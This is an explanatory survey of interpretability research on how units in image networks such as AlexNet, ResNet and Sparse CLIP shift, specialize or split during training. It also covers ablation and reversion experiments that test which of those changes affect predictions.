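Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that units in conv5 became texture or material detectors before they became object or part detectors. They had looked for changes such as a unit learning stripes or patches of fur first and turning into a zebra or dog detector later.

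Khan and colleagues saw what looks like that sequence. They trained a ResNet-18 for 40 epochs on 1,000 photographs from each of the 365 Places365 categories, and it reached 47.5% accuracy. They used CLIP-Dissect to label the units in its last group of convolutional layers, and showed the results after epochs 1, 10 and 40.

After the first epoch, the units were clustered near the word "texture" on the concept map. The images that most strongly activated the tracked units showed lines, patterns and textures, and no unit counted as an object or scene detector. Unit 168, for example, had the label "zigzagged". The units then spread out across the map, and Khan and colleagues report that the units mostly stayed near their concepts for the last 30 epochs.

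The learning rate probably doesn't explain that early settling. The rate fell gradually during training, and a very low rate would hold any unit in place. But if the schedule ran over the full 40 epochs, as is usual, the rate at epoch 10 was still about 85% of its original value. There is little evidence about how individual units change, though. The paper traces only three, and one of them, unit 373, kept a texture label to the end.

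### How both findings could hold

The two teams may have looked at different points in training. One epoch of 365,000 images in batches of 256 takes about 1,426 iterations, so Khan and colleagues' first snapshot comes well before AlexNet's object detectors appear at 10,000 iterations, and even before unit 138 detects snowy mountains. Their next snapshot, at more than 15,000 iterations, comes after both. AlexNet could have had a texture stage during the same early period, with scores too low to count. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, a unit whose best label is "lined" with an IoU of 0.02 is not a texture detector, so if it later became a car detector, they would not count the change as a transition.

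However, iteration counts aren't directly comparable between networks. ResNet-18 uses batch normalization, which speeds up training, so it may have learned more per iteration than AlexNet did. The first ResNet-18 snapshot and the first object detectors in AlexNet both come after about one pass through the data.

The labelling methods also differ, and early in training dissection may miss texture units that CLIP-Dissect can label. Broden has separate labels for lined, striped, banded and zigzagged textures. An early unit that responds to all kinds of stripes would split its overlap among these labels and might not reach the 0.04 threshold for any of them.

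To check whether the labelling method mattered, Khan and colleagues repeated the analysis in an appendix with network dissection and again with MILAN, which writes a short description of each unit. Both times, the three tracked units started in a cluster and moved toward their final concepts. The main difference was that network dissection labelled unit 373 "amphitheatre" instead of giving it a texture label.

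This check is weaker than it sounds, because the concept map would show a cluster that spreads out even if no unit ever detected a texture. A unit's position is an average of all the concept vectors, weighted by its scores. Take a unit that responds to buses from the start and merely gets better at it. Suppose its IoU is zero for the other 1,196 Broden concepts, and use the temperature from the main experiment, 0.01:

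| IoU with "bus" | Weight of "bus" in the unit's position |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0.10 | 95% |

When a unit's IoU is 0.02, the other concepts hold 99.4% of the weight, so the unit sits in the middle of the map with every other weak unit. As its IoU rises, it moves outward to "bus". The dissection run therefore shows that scores rose and that units ended up in different places, but the movement alone doesn't show that they began with textures. The early labels and top images from CLIP-Dissect are better evidence for a texture stage.

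Broden's categories also cause confusion, because its object category includes simple concepts. Sky, grass, water and road all count as objects, although a unit could detect them by color and texture alone. The AlexNet units that first detected roads and later detected cars or airplanes moved to a more complex concept while staying in the object category. Simple objects could therefore come first even if no unit ever moved from the texture category to the object category.

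The ResNet-18 probably went through a brief early stage of simple patterns. Whether AlexNet did too is an open question. Answering it would require recording the top label of every conv5 unit before iteration 10,000, including labels below the cutoff, and counting how many of the later object detectors had a texture label first.

### Lower layers settle first

In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues reported that lower layers contain simpler concepts. This finding describes where concepts are in a trained network, not when they form, but people sometimes treat the order across layers as an order in time. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, found that class-specific features became more common as training went on. They related this to a finding they attribute to *Network Dissection*, that low-level features form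 earlier in training.

Separate evidence suggests that lower layers also finish learning sooner. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a modified AlexNet on ImageNet for 70 epochs. At eight points between epochs 1 and 64, they projected each sampled unit's strongest activation back into an image to show which pattern had caused it. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50.

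This finding is compatible with object detectors appearing after a single pass, because Zeiler and Fergus judged when the pictures stopped developing, which can be long after a unit first responds to an object. Each unit's picture also depends on a single training image, so the picture of a dog unit can change suddenly when a different dog image becomes the one that activates it most strongly, even if the unit itself hardly changes.

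Broad distinctions between classes come early too. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) examined which ImageNet classes a standard AlexNet confused with each other after each epoch. After one epoch, the network could already separate large groups, such as natural objects and artifacts. Subgroups emerged in the second epoch, and by the end of training most of the remaining confusions were within narrow groups. The responses of units in the early layers changed little after the second epoch, and low-level features could separate the large groups almost as well as the output layer could.

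### Class-selective units in the first epoch

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found a pattern that doesn't fit a steady progression from simple to complex. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and measured how strongly each unit favored a single class:

selectivity = (μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>rest</sub>) ÷ (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>rest</sub>)

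Here μ<sub>max</sub> is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ<sub>rest</sub> is its average for all other classes. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. A unit that averages 3 for goldfish and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and a unit with the same average for every class has a selectivity of 0.

Average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four groups of layers. It then fell quickly over the next three to five epochs in the early and intermediate groups, but stayed high in the last group. Units in the lower layers were therefore more closely tied to particular classes near the start of training than later. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they began as general pattern detectors and specialized afterwards.

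Ranadive and colleagues suspect that the network begins by learning crude shortcuts. During the first epochs, early and late layers represented images in very similar ways, which suggests that the network was still doing something close to one linear calculation, with all its layers learning the same shortcuts. These shortcuts were useful. When the team added a loss term to suppress selectivity from the start, the final network was significantly less accurate, but suppressing it from epoch 5 onward made little difference.

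However, selective units don't have to detect anything complex. A unit that responds to blue will favor classes that people photograph at sea. The result is compatible with networks relying on simple cues first, but it suggests that a unit can become selective for a class without going through a general-purpose stage.

### Complex features tend to come later

The most direct test of whether a feature's complexity affects when it appears in training uses no human labels. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and extracted 10,000 features from its penultimate layer. Each feature is a direction in the layer's activation space, so it usually combines several units.

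They defined a feature as complex if it takes many layers to compute. For every layer, they measured how much a linear model that reads the layer's activations can tell us about the feature's final value, a quantity I. The complexity K of a feature z is

K(z) = 1 − (1 ÷ n) × Σ I(layer ℓ → z)

where the sum runs over the n layers they tested. A feature that a linear model can already read in the first layers has a low K. One that becomes readable only at the end has a high K. They measured timing in the same way, replacing the layers with the penultimate layer at each epoch:

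Λ(z) = 1 − (1 ÷ e) × Σ I(epoch i → z)

where e is the number of epochs. A high Λ means that the feature became readable late in training.

The simple features included sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features related to people and trademarks were moderately complex, and ears, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. Complex features tended to appear later. The correlation between complexity and timing was close to 0.5, so complexity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in timing.

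Even that may be an overestimate. Some features are probably hard for any linear model to predict, perhaps because they are rare or noisy. These would score high on both measures and strengthen the correlation without having much to do with the order of learning. The analysis also starts from the features of the finished network, so if many units detected zigzags for one epoch and then stopped, their zigzag features would not be among the 10,000.

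Fel and colleagues partly addressed this by extracting a new set of features at every epoch. Their average complexity rose rapidly at first and then levelled off, which fits a short early stage of simple patterns. Yet at the end of the first epoch, the features that mattered most to the network's predictions were not especially simple. The network came to rely clearly on simple features only later, partly because it learned to compute its most important features in earlier layers.

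The experiment also suggests why AlexNet and ResNet-18 might behave differently. A ResNet has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Fel and colleagues found that these connections carry simple features to the end of the network almost unchanged. AlexNet has no skip connections. In the first epoch, the last layers of a ResNet may therefore respond to textures that lower layers have already learned, while AlexNet's conv5 still detects little. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

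### Why simple patterns might come first

Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, studied the question mathematically. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). In images with the same statistics everywhere, such as patches of cloth, the amplitudes determine how the brightness of two pixels is related. The phases carry the more complicated relations, including edges. Combining the amplitudes of a snake photograph with the phases of a bird photograph gives an image that looks like a noisy bird.

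Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. They tested it on ordinary patches and on patches with phases swapped between the two fabrics. At first, the network did about equally well on both, so it was using only the amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches than on the ordinary ones, because it had begun to use the phases too.

In theory, the delay could be very long. For a single artificial neuron trained on synthetic images whose waves are equally strong at all frequencies, learning a signal carried only by phases provably takes on the order of N³ examples, where N is the number of pixels. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, N³ is about 17 million. In natural images, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones, and calculations suggest that this reduces the requirement to little more than N examples.

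Their experiments support this. Learning started later when they made all amplitudes equal, both in the small network and in a ResNet-18 trained on ten groups of ImageNet classes. With natural amplitudes, the small network began to use phases soon after it began to learn. A simple stage this short would be easy to miss between checkpoints. It also differs somewhat from the stage that Khan and colleagues describe, because recognizing a zigzag already requires edges.

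The order may also depend more on frequency than on simplicity. *Position* (2026), which argues for a science of AI based on training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks first learn patterns that are disproportionately common, and that common patterns in nature happen to be simple. This would explain much of what Fel and colleagues found, since lines and skies appear in far more photographs than whiskers do. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a dataset in which some simple patterns are rare and some complex ones are common.

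A preference for simple cues can last much longer than the first epoch. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, examined checkpoints of an openly available version of CLIP from random weights to epoch 65. They showed it images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and checked which of the two class names CLIP matched more closely to each image. The preference for texture was strong early in training and gradually declined. But the experiment measured the output of the whole network, so the texture units may have stayed the same while the output came to depend on them less.

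### The training objective can prevent the move to objects

Khan and colleagues also compared two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, including dogs, cats and cars. One network was trained normally and the other adversarially. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each image to increase the network's loss, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, and the network then learns from the altered image. This makes the network less likely to misclassify altered images but somewhat less accurate on unaltered ones.

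After 40 epochs, the last group of convolutional layers contained very different detectors in the two networks:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Color units | 2 | 30 |
| Dog units | 15 | 1 |
| Car units | 11 | 3 |
| Cat units | 10 | 3 |
| Accuracy on normal images | 94.29% | 83.42% |
| Accuracy on altered images | near 0% | 50.00% |

The two networks' concepts were more similar early on and began to diverge after epoch 5. By epoch 10, the ordinary network had many units for the classes it was learning to recognize, while the other still relied on colors. Small changes to the pixels leave a large patch of green still green, but Khan and colleagues suggest that such changes can disrupt the fine detail that objects, parts and scenes often depend on.

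They report seeing the same pattern in several trained models, although the published counts come from one pair. The labelling method is unlikely to have created the contrast, because CLIP-Dissect's penalty for widely shared labels should have reduced the number of dog labels in the ordinary network and of color labels in the other. So with the same architecture and photographs, a different training objective was enough to keep most units from developing into object detectors.

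Networks trained without human labels often develop texture detectors too. Zhou and colleagues dissected twelve such networks, trained on tasks such as adding color to gray photographs or tracking patches through a video, and found many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Recognizing textures may be enough for tasks like these. A network trained to predict the sounds accompanying video frames developed some object detectors, perhaps because knowing whether a person or a car is in view helps predict the sound.

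## How single units switch, specialize and split during training

A layer can have ten dog detectors at one checkpoint and ten different ones at the next, so researchers have to track single units to see whether they changed. Several teams have published such histories. In some, a unit switches from one concept to another. In others, it specializes, going from detecting a simple pattern to detecting a specific object. There is much less evidence of splitting, where several units divide up a concept that one unit used to cover. Nearly all of the histories are examples that researchers picked, so they show that a change can happen but not how often.

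### From roads to cars and airplanes

Zhou and colleagues traced six conv5 units through the training of their Places205 AlexNet. Two of them changed what they detected, unit 74 from roads to cars and unit 108 from roads to airplanes.

The team doesn't explain why both units started with roads. One possible reason is that cars and airplanes usually stand on flat gray surfaces, so the patch of a photograph that affects a conv5 unit will often contain both a car and some road. This matters because, in gradient descent, an image has no effect on a unit's weights wherever that unit's activation is zero. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, describe the extreme case, in which units that output zero for every input never change.

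A road detector is active in traffic scenes, so those scenes keep adjusting its weights. If detecting cars helps the network tell a highway from a country lane, small updates could gradually turn the road detector into a car detector. A unit that is inactive in street scenes could not change this way. Shared shapes may also make switching easier, since the edge of a road, the underside of a car and the body of an airplane are all long and fairly straight.

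This is an interpretation. One could test it by training a network on photographs in which cars rarely appear on roads and checking whether road detectors still turn into car detectors. Another possibility is that unit 74 responded all along to wheels and the asphalt beneath them, and its label switched because "road" and "car" scored almost equally. Its IoU with "road" after the switch would help distinguish the two explanations.

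Six units is also a very small sample. Even if Zhou and colleagues had chosen them at random, finding two that switched would be consistent with anywhere from about 4% to 78% of all units switching.

### From dark backgrounds to birds' heads

Park and colleagues' clearest example of specialization is a unit in InceptionV3, a convolutional network they trained on ImageNet. After epoch 1, the unit responded to dark backgrounds. By epoch 11 it responded to circles with a dark eye, and by epoch 121 to heads with a dark eye. Each later pattern includes part of the previous one, as we would expect if the unit was adding detail to a pattern it already detected.

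The history covers only three epochs, which Park and colleagues chose because the network's training accuracy was then closest to 25%, 50% and 75%. It doesn't show what the unit detected in the 110 epochs between the second and the third.

How Park and colleagues found the unit also affects what we can learn from it. They searched for changes that helped the network recognize goldfinches, so the unit they found was very likely to end up detecting something birdlike. The same search for Shetland sheepdogs, in ConvNeXt, found units that had moved from detecting abstract patterns to detecting dogs. They write that "some neurons" become more specialized but don't say what share.

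It can be hard to say whether a unit has specialized or switched, because the answer can depend largely on how people describe its images. In VGG16, another ImageNet network, the search for changes that helped with the class "bow tie" found a unit that first responded to orange circles and later to hands. Over 70% of the bow tie photographs show a person wearing one. The unit specialized if the orange circles are described as round, skin-colored patches, but it switched if they are described as oranges and lamps.

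### Following the coordinates of Sparse CLIP

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, trained a version of CLIP whose units, the coordinates of its output vector, are easier to follow. In ordinary CLIP, a single coordinate has no special meaning. Rotating all the image and text vectors together leaves every similarity score unchanged, so training doesn't favor aligning a concept with one coordinate.

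Qin and colleagues set negative outputs to zero and widened the output vector 72-fold, from 768 coordinates to 55,296.

The first change works because CLIP's score for an image and a text is a sum of products, one for each coordinate. When no entry is negative, the products can't cancel out, and every coordinate active in both vectors raises the score. A photograph of a dog and the word "waterfall" can score zero only if they share no active coordinate. Training lowers the scores of mismatched pairs, so it pushes unrelated concepts onto different coordinates. Most rotations would also bring back negative values, so the coordinates can no longer be freely replaced with mixtures of them.

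Tests on a smaller model showed that both changes were needed. Widening the vector alone left every coordinate active for every input, and removing negative values alone lowered accuracy. In the full-size model that the team studied most closely, roughly 260 coordinates (about 0.47%) are active for a given input. That model averaged 75.1% accuracy on six image-classification tests, the same as an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison, but was somewhat worse at finding the photograph that matches a caption (41.8% versus 45.5%).

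The team saved checkpoints at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. At each one, they looked up which of 98,619 words and 80,000 images activated each coordinate most strongly. No separate labelling network is necessary, because the coordinates respond to words directly. These are the histories they describe:

| Coordinate | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog rose" | red fruits and assorted creatures | rose hips, then dog roses |
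| 40397 | goatees | Ryan Gosling, then David Beckham |
| 38195 | sports pictures | soccer players, then Lionel Messi |
| 10884 | eye makeup | conjunctivitis |
| "British" | British-style houses | British cities, money, buildings and food |

The Messi coordinate specialized from sports in general to one sport, then to one player. The dog rose coordinate also narrowed, though it still responds to rose hips, the fruit of the dog rose. The top word for coordinate 10884 became "conjunctivitis", but some of its top images still show eye makeup. Qin and colleagues suggest that the model may have trouble distinguishing makeup from inflamed eyes.

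The "British" coordinate broadened instead, from one kind of house to a whole culture. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also found broadening in Pythia-1B, an openly available language model. Some of its features first detected particular tokens (words or pieces of words) and later covered whole grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. Training can therefore broaden a unit, although most published examples from image models show units narrowing.

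Coordinate 40397 first specialized, going from detecting goatees to detecting one bearded actor, Gosling, and then switched from Gosling to Beckham. The model could still detect Gosling because another coordinate became a Gosling detector at the same time as the switch. This is an example of a concept moving between coordinates within a layer, which looks like a loss to anyone who tracks only one index.

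Most coordinates already respond to both images and text at the 1% checkpoint. Qin and colleagues conclude that concepts emerge in both forms early, rather than starting as separate image and text detectors that later merge. The Messi coordinate is an exception, since it responded only to images at first. But by the 1% checkpoint, the model had already processed about 130 million image-text pairs, some fifty times the number of images AlexNet had processed when its first object detectors appeared. Separate detectors could therefore have formed and merged well before this first checkpoint.

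At the 1% checkpoint, the activation density of all the coordinates together, which measures how often and how strongly they are active, was about ten times higher than at the end of training. On average, then, coordinates came to respond to far fewer inputs. Part of this narrowing happened because Qin and colleagues designed the vectors to be sparse, so it's weak evidence that units in an ordinary network narrow as much.

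### Knowledge or noise

Qin and colleagues leave open whether these transformations reflect knowledge the model is gaining or just noise in training, and whether the changes are related to performance.

Learning to tell Messi from other soccer players is a gain for the model, and the coordinate's history is consistent with that. It's harder to see what the model gained by moving Gosling from one coordinate to another. Perhaps the first coordinate happened to receive a run of Beckham photographs while a second was already starting to respond to Gosling.

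Training the model again from the same initial weights, with the data in a different order, would help show how much coordinate 40397's path depended on chance. If it became a Beckham detector in only one of the two runs, its path depended heavily on chance, even if both models learned to recognize Beckham.

The way examples are chosen may make units' paths through training look more directed than they are. People notice a coordinate because it ends as a clean detector for Messi, and then trace it back. *TopK Language Models* (2025) does something similar with text. Its models keep only the strongest activations in a layer, so one can follow a unit by its index, as in Sparse CLIP. Unit 894 gradually came to respond to the word "work", but it was found by searching the finished model for a unit specialized for that concept. A unit that drifted from one vague pattern to another would be unlikely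 to appear in any of these papers.

### How widespread specialization is

Two kinds of measurement don't rely on a few selected examples. One counts class-specific features across a network at different points in training. Järve and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet for 300 epochs. At each checkpoint they used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. They called a feature class-specific if its second-strongest class activated it less than half as much as its strongest class did.

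| Epoch | Active features | Class-specific | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% |

The share quadrupled, with most of the increase in the first 100 epochs. But these counts come from separate autoencoders, without tracking individual features from one row to the next, so broad features may have become narrower, or they may have vanished while new, narrow ones appeared. The pattern isn't universal, since Ranadive and colleagues found that units in the lower layers of ResNet-50 became less class-selective after the first epoch.

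The other measurement looks for distinctions that the training labels don't reward. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 groups of five. One group, for instance, consists of orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. *Intraclass clustering* (2021) reports on networks that learned only the group labels, so they never had to tell a rose from a tulip. A later thesis on the same work, *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), gives the measure in full. For each class, it scores how well a unit separates that class from the other four in its group:

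selectivity = (μ<sub>class</sub> − μ<sub>others</sub>) ÷ (σ<sub>class</sub> + σ<sub>others</sub>)

Here μ is the unit's average response before negative values become zero, and σ is the standard deviation of those responses. If a unit averages 3 on rockets and 1 on the other vehicles in the group, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each, its selectivity for rockets is 2.

The class with the most selective unit was "rocket". During training, that unit's responses to rockets gradually separated from its responses to the rest of the group, as if the network had been learning to recognize rockets. The best unit for "ray" (the fish), the class in the middle of the ranking, changed in the same way, but less. Very few classes had a unit as selective as the one for rockets.

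This evidence is stronger for including a middling case rather than only the best examples. It still describes the best unit for each class, and typical units may not show the same separation. The separation does seem related to how well a network learns. Across 192 combinations of training settings, networks with more selective units tended to do better on new images. The rank correlation was 0.69 when the measure used only the best unit for each class (1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated).

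### What a split would look like

A split would mean that one unit covered a concept at first and several units later covered different parts of it. The unit can't literally divide, because the number of units in a layer is fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 100 images that most activate a unit early in training show 60 long-haired and 40 short-haired dogs. Later, the same unit responds strongly to 55 of the long-haired dogs and almost none of the other images, while a second unit responds to 36 of the short-haired dogs. Together, the two units cover nearly all of the original images, with hardly any overlap.

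That pattern alone wouldn't establish a split, because many new dog detectors would also divide up the old unit's images. We would need to see that the first unit responded to both kinds of dog, then stopped responding to one as the second unit began to. We would also need to know what the second unit detected earlier, since it might have started as a near-copy of the first or as a detector for something unrelated, such as carpets.

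None of the studies that trace units in image networks reports a test like this. The Gosling case comes closest to having the right data because it follows two coordinates at once, but in it a concept moves from one to the other without splitting.

### Splitting in sparse autoencoders is a different thing

In work on sparse autoencoders, "feature splitting" usually means that one feature becomes several when researchers analyze the same trained network with a larger dictionary, which is the autoencoder's list of available features. The term does not usually refer to a change in the network during training. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature in a small dictionary that becomes separate features for question marks, periods and commas in a larger one. The paper also cites a finding that when the dictionary doubles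 in size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) writes this relation in terms of sets. If θ is the set of inputs that activate the broad feature, and θ<sub>1</sub>, …, θ<sub>r</sub> are the sets for the narrow ones, then

θ ≈ θ<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ θ<sub>r</sub>, with θ<sub>j</sub> ∩ θ<sub>l</sub> ≈ ∅ for any two of them

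The narrow features together cover what the broad one covered, and they barely overlap. The dog example above has the same form but a different cause, since its left side would come from an early checkpoint and its right side from a later one, with the number of units fixed. In an autoencoder, both sides come from the same network weights, and only the dictionary has grown.

Specialization in the model is easy to confuse with splitting in the autoencoder when researchers train a new autoencoder at every checkpoint. Järve and colleagues kept the dictionary the same size, but the number of active features still rose by 70% between epochs 1 and 300. An autoencoder that uses more features can make finer distinctions, so some of the increase in class-specific features could come from splitting rather than from specialization in the transformer's own representation.

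### Indirect evidence for splits

The best reason to expect real splits comes from small networks. Xu and colleagues review experiments on condensation, in which units in the same layer develop nearly the same weights, up to a scaling factor, and form clusters. Two units whose incoming weights point in the same direction act as one, because the next layer can get exactly the same result from a single unit with a larger outgoing weight.

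Early in training, the units form only a few clusters, and the number of clusters usually grows as training continues. In one experiment, a network with 100 hidden units learned a curve made of four simple pieces, and its units gathered around a growing number of distinct directions as the fit improved. A cluster that acts as one unit and then separates into two would effectively be a unit that splits.

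This happens most clearly when the initial weights are very small. These experiments don't label the units with concepts. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the last convolutional layer showed clusters, but Xu and colleagues examined only the finished network, so we can't tell whether the clusters had been dividing or merging.

A cluster also needs some difference between its units before it can split. Exact copies with the same incoming and outgoing weights would receive the same updates and stay identical. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) names dropout as one thing that can separate them, because it sometimes switches off one copy while the other keeps learning. In ordinary training, units start with different random weights, so near-copies already have small differences that can grow.

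The same process may occur in larger networks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that, in networks trained for 400 epochs on part of ImageNet, longer training generally left less redundancy among the units. This could happen if near-copies came to cover different parts of one concept or if they switched to unrelated concepts.

Theory predicts that broad distinctions come before fine ones, but it doesn't say that single units split. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyzes simple linear networks, in which the output is just a weighted sum of the inputs. It breaks the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, called modes, and shows that the time needed to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its strength:

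learning time ∝ 1 ÷ s

If the difference between plants and animals has a strength of 8 and the difference between oaks and pines has a strength of 2, the network takes four times as long to learn the difference between oaks and pines. In data organized like a family tree, the broad branches have the strongest modes, so the network separates them first. But a mode is generally spread over many units, so the network could learn to distinguish plants from animals, and later oaks from pines, without any single unit ever detecting plants in general.

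*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* found that AlexNet's mistakes follow the same order. The paper's tool can also show subclasses inside a single class. For example, different kinds of mushroom activate different units but still lead to the same answer. The concept is therefore divided among several units, but this result comes from a trained network and doesn't show whether one unit ever covered all of it.

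Sparse CLIP's checkpoints would be good for testing whether concepts split during training. One could take the images that activated the goatee coordinate at 1% of training and check which coordinates respond to them at 100%. If Gosling, Beckham and a few other bearded men each had a coordinate by then, and those coordinates had hardly responded to beards before, the original concept would have split. Repeating this for all 55,296 coordinates would give the rate at which concepts split.

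## Which changes in units affect predictions, and what failed training looks like

When a unit changes from detecting roads to detecting cars, the network's predictions change only if later layers use that unit's output. The simplest way to check this is to set the unit's output to zero and see which photographs the network now gets wrong.

### Removing units from a finished network

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this with a VGG16 trained on Places365, whose last convolutional layer has 512 units. For each scene class, they ranked the units by how much accuracy the network lost without each one. They then removed whole groups of units without retraining the network. These are the results for "ski resort":

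| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would give 50% in the middle column and 0.27% in the last. The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without the top 20, the network could barely recognize that class, but its accuracy over all classes fell by only 0.7 points. Other classes behaved the same way. Removing each class's own top 20 units reduced average accuracy on the two-way test to 53.0%.

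Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a single unit, a bed detector, from conv5 of a Places365 AlexNet. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. If that unit had come to detect something else during training, a plot of overall accuracy would hardly have shown it.

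For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. That share is probably a little high, because it uses each unit's largest drop across 365 classes, and with 200 test images per class, some large drops will occur by chance. But in the paper's examples, the classes whose accuracy fell most matched what the unit detected. Removing a waterfall unit, for instance, lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

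### ConceptEvo's importance score

Those experiments used networks that had already been trained. Park and colleagues wanted to know which changes during training help a network recognize a class, so ConceptEvo scores each change in addition to mapping the units.

Take a photograph of a bow tie, and suppose a unit's activation map for it differs between epoch 5 and epoch 21. Start with the network from epoch 5, and move this one unit's map a tiny step toward its later values. If the network's raw score for "bow tie" (the logit, before conversion to a probability) goes up, the change helps with this photograph. Mathematically, this is a directional derivative:

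S(x) = ∇h(Z(x)) · ΔZ(x)

Here Z(x) contains the whole layer's activations for image x at the earlier checkpoint, and h is the class score that the rest of the earlier network computes from them. The gradient ∇h is the rate at which the class score rises with each activation. ΔZ(x) is the unit's later map minus its earlier map, with zeros for every other unit. The dot is an inner product, as before.

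The importance of the change is the share of the class's images for which S is positive:

I = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of class images)

Here is an invented example with four photographs and a unit that has only one position:

| Photograph | Earlier activation | Later activation | Gradient | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
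| 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.00 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the importance is 0.75. The second photograph counts as much as the fourth, although the unit barely changed on the second.

In VGG16, the unit that switched from detecting orange circles to detecting hands has an importance of 0.92 for "bow tie", so the change helps with 92% of the bow tie images. Many other units with important changes for this class came to detect hands, necks or faces, which makes sense because over 70% of the photographs show a person wearing the bow tie.

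The two percentages don't quite fit together. If the true share of wearers is close to 70%, nobody wears the bow tie in about 30 of every 100 images. The change fails to help on only 8 of every 100, so it must help on at least 22 of those 30, or nearly three quarters. Some of those 22 may still contain a hand. It's also possible that this unit's output raises the bow tie score whatever the photograph shows.

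An importance near zero usually means that the unit's change was harmful, lowering the class score on nearly every image. A unit that didn't change also has an importance of zero, because its S is never above zero. A change with no consistent effect would have an importance somewhere in the middle of the range.

### Putting old activations back

The derivative describes a tiny step in the earlier network, but the real changes are large, and the later layers change as well. Park and colleagues therefore tested the score by undoing changes in the later network. They chose the checkpoints where training accuracy was closest to 25%, 50% and 75%:

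| Network | First interval | Second interval |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | epoch 5 to 21 | epoch 21 to 207 |
| InceptionV3 | epoch 1 to 11 | epoch 11 to 121 |
| ConvNeXt | epoch 1 to 3 | epoch 3 to 96 |

For a given class and interval, they computed the importance of every unit's change on 128 of the class's images, about a tenth of the total. Within each layer, they sorted the units into four equal groups by importance. They then ran the later network with one group's activation maps replaced by those the same units had produced at the earlier checkpoint, and averaged the change in accuracy over the layers. They did this for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and repeated everything five times with new image samples.

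In all three networks, the more important the reverted changes were, the more accuracy fell. Reverting a random quarter of the units lowered accuracy more than reverting the third group but less than reverting the second. The main pattern was the same on test images, so it doesn't depend on the images that the networks had trained on. The five repeats agreed almost perfectly, but only the images varied between them, so they don't show whether a second VGG16, trained from new random weights, would behave the same way.

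Reverting the least important changes sometimes raised accuracy. Park and colleagues suggest that these changes may interfere with recognizing the class. This fits the formula, which should place changes that lowered the class score in the lowest group. Such a change can still help the network as a whole. For example, a unit that moves from bow ties to wheels makes bow ties harder to recognize and cars easier. Similarly, in the removal experiments, Bau and colleagues improved accuracy for ski resorts by removing the units that mattered least to that class.

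### What a mixture of two checkpoints can show

When accuracy falls after a reversion, the network may be missing what the unit had learned, or its later layers may be responding badly to a combination of activations that no photograph would produce.

The second problem is hard to avoid, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two units, plotted as a point, always stay within a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then possible states. Combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the circle. Given enough swaps, the same thing happens with any region except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

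An unnatural state is harmless if the next layer's weights cancel the difference, because the rest of the network then computes exactly what it would have computed anyway. But Grant and colleagues also built examples in which an unnatural state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave unused. The output can then match the researcher's prediction for a different reason than the researcher assumed.

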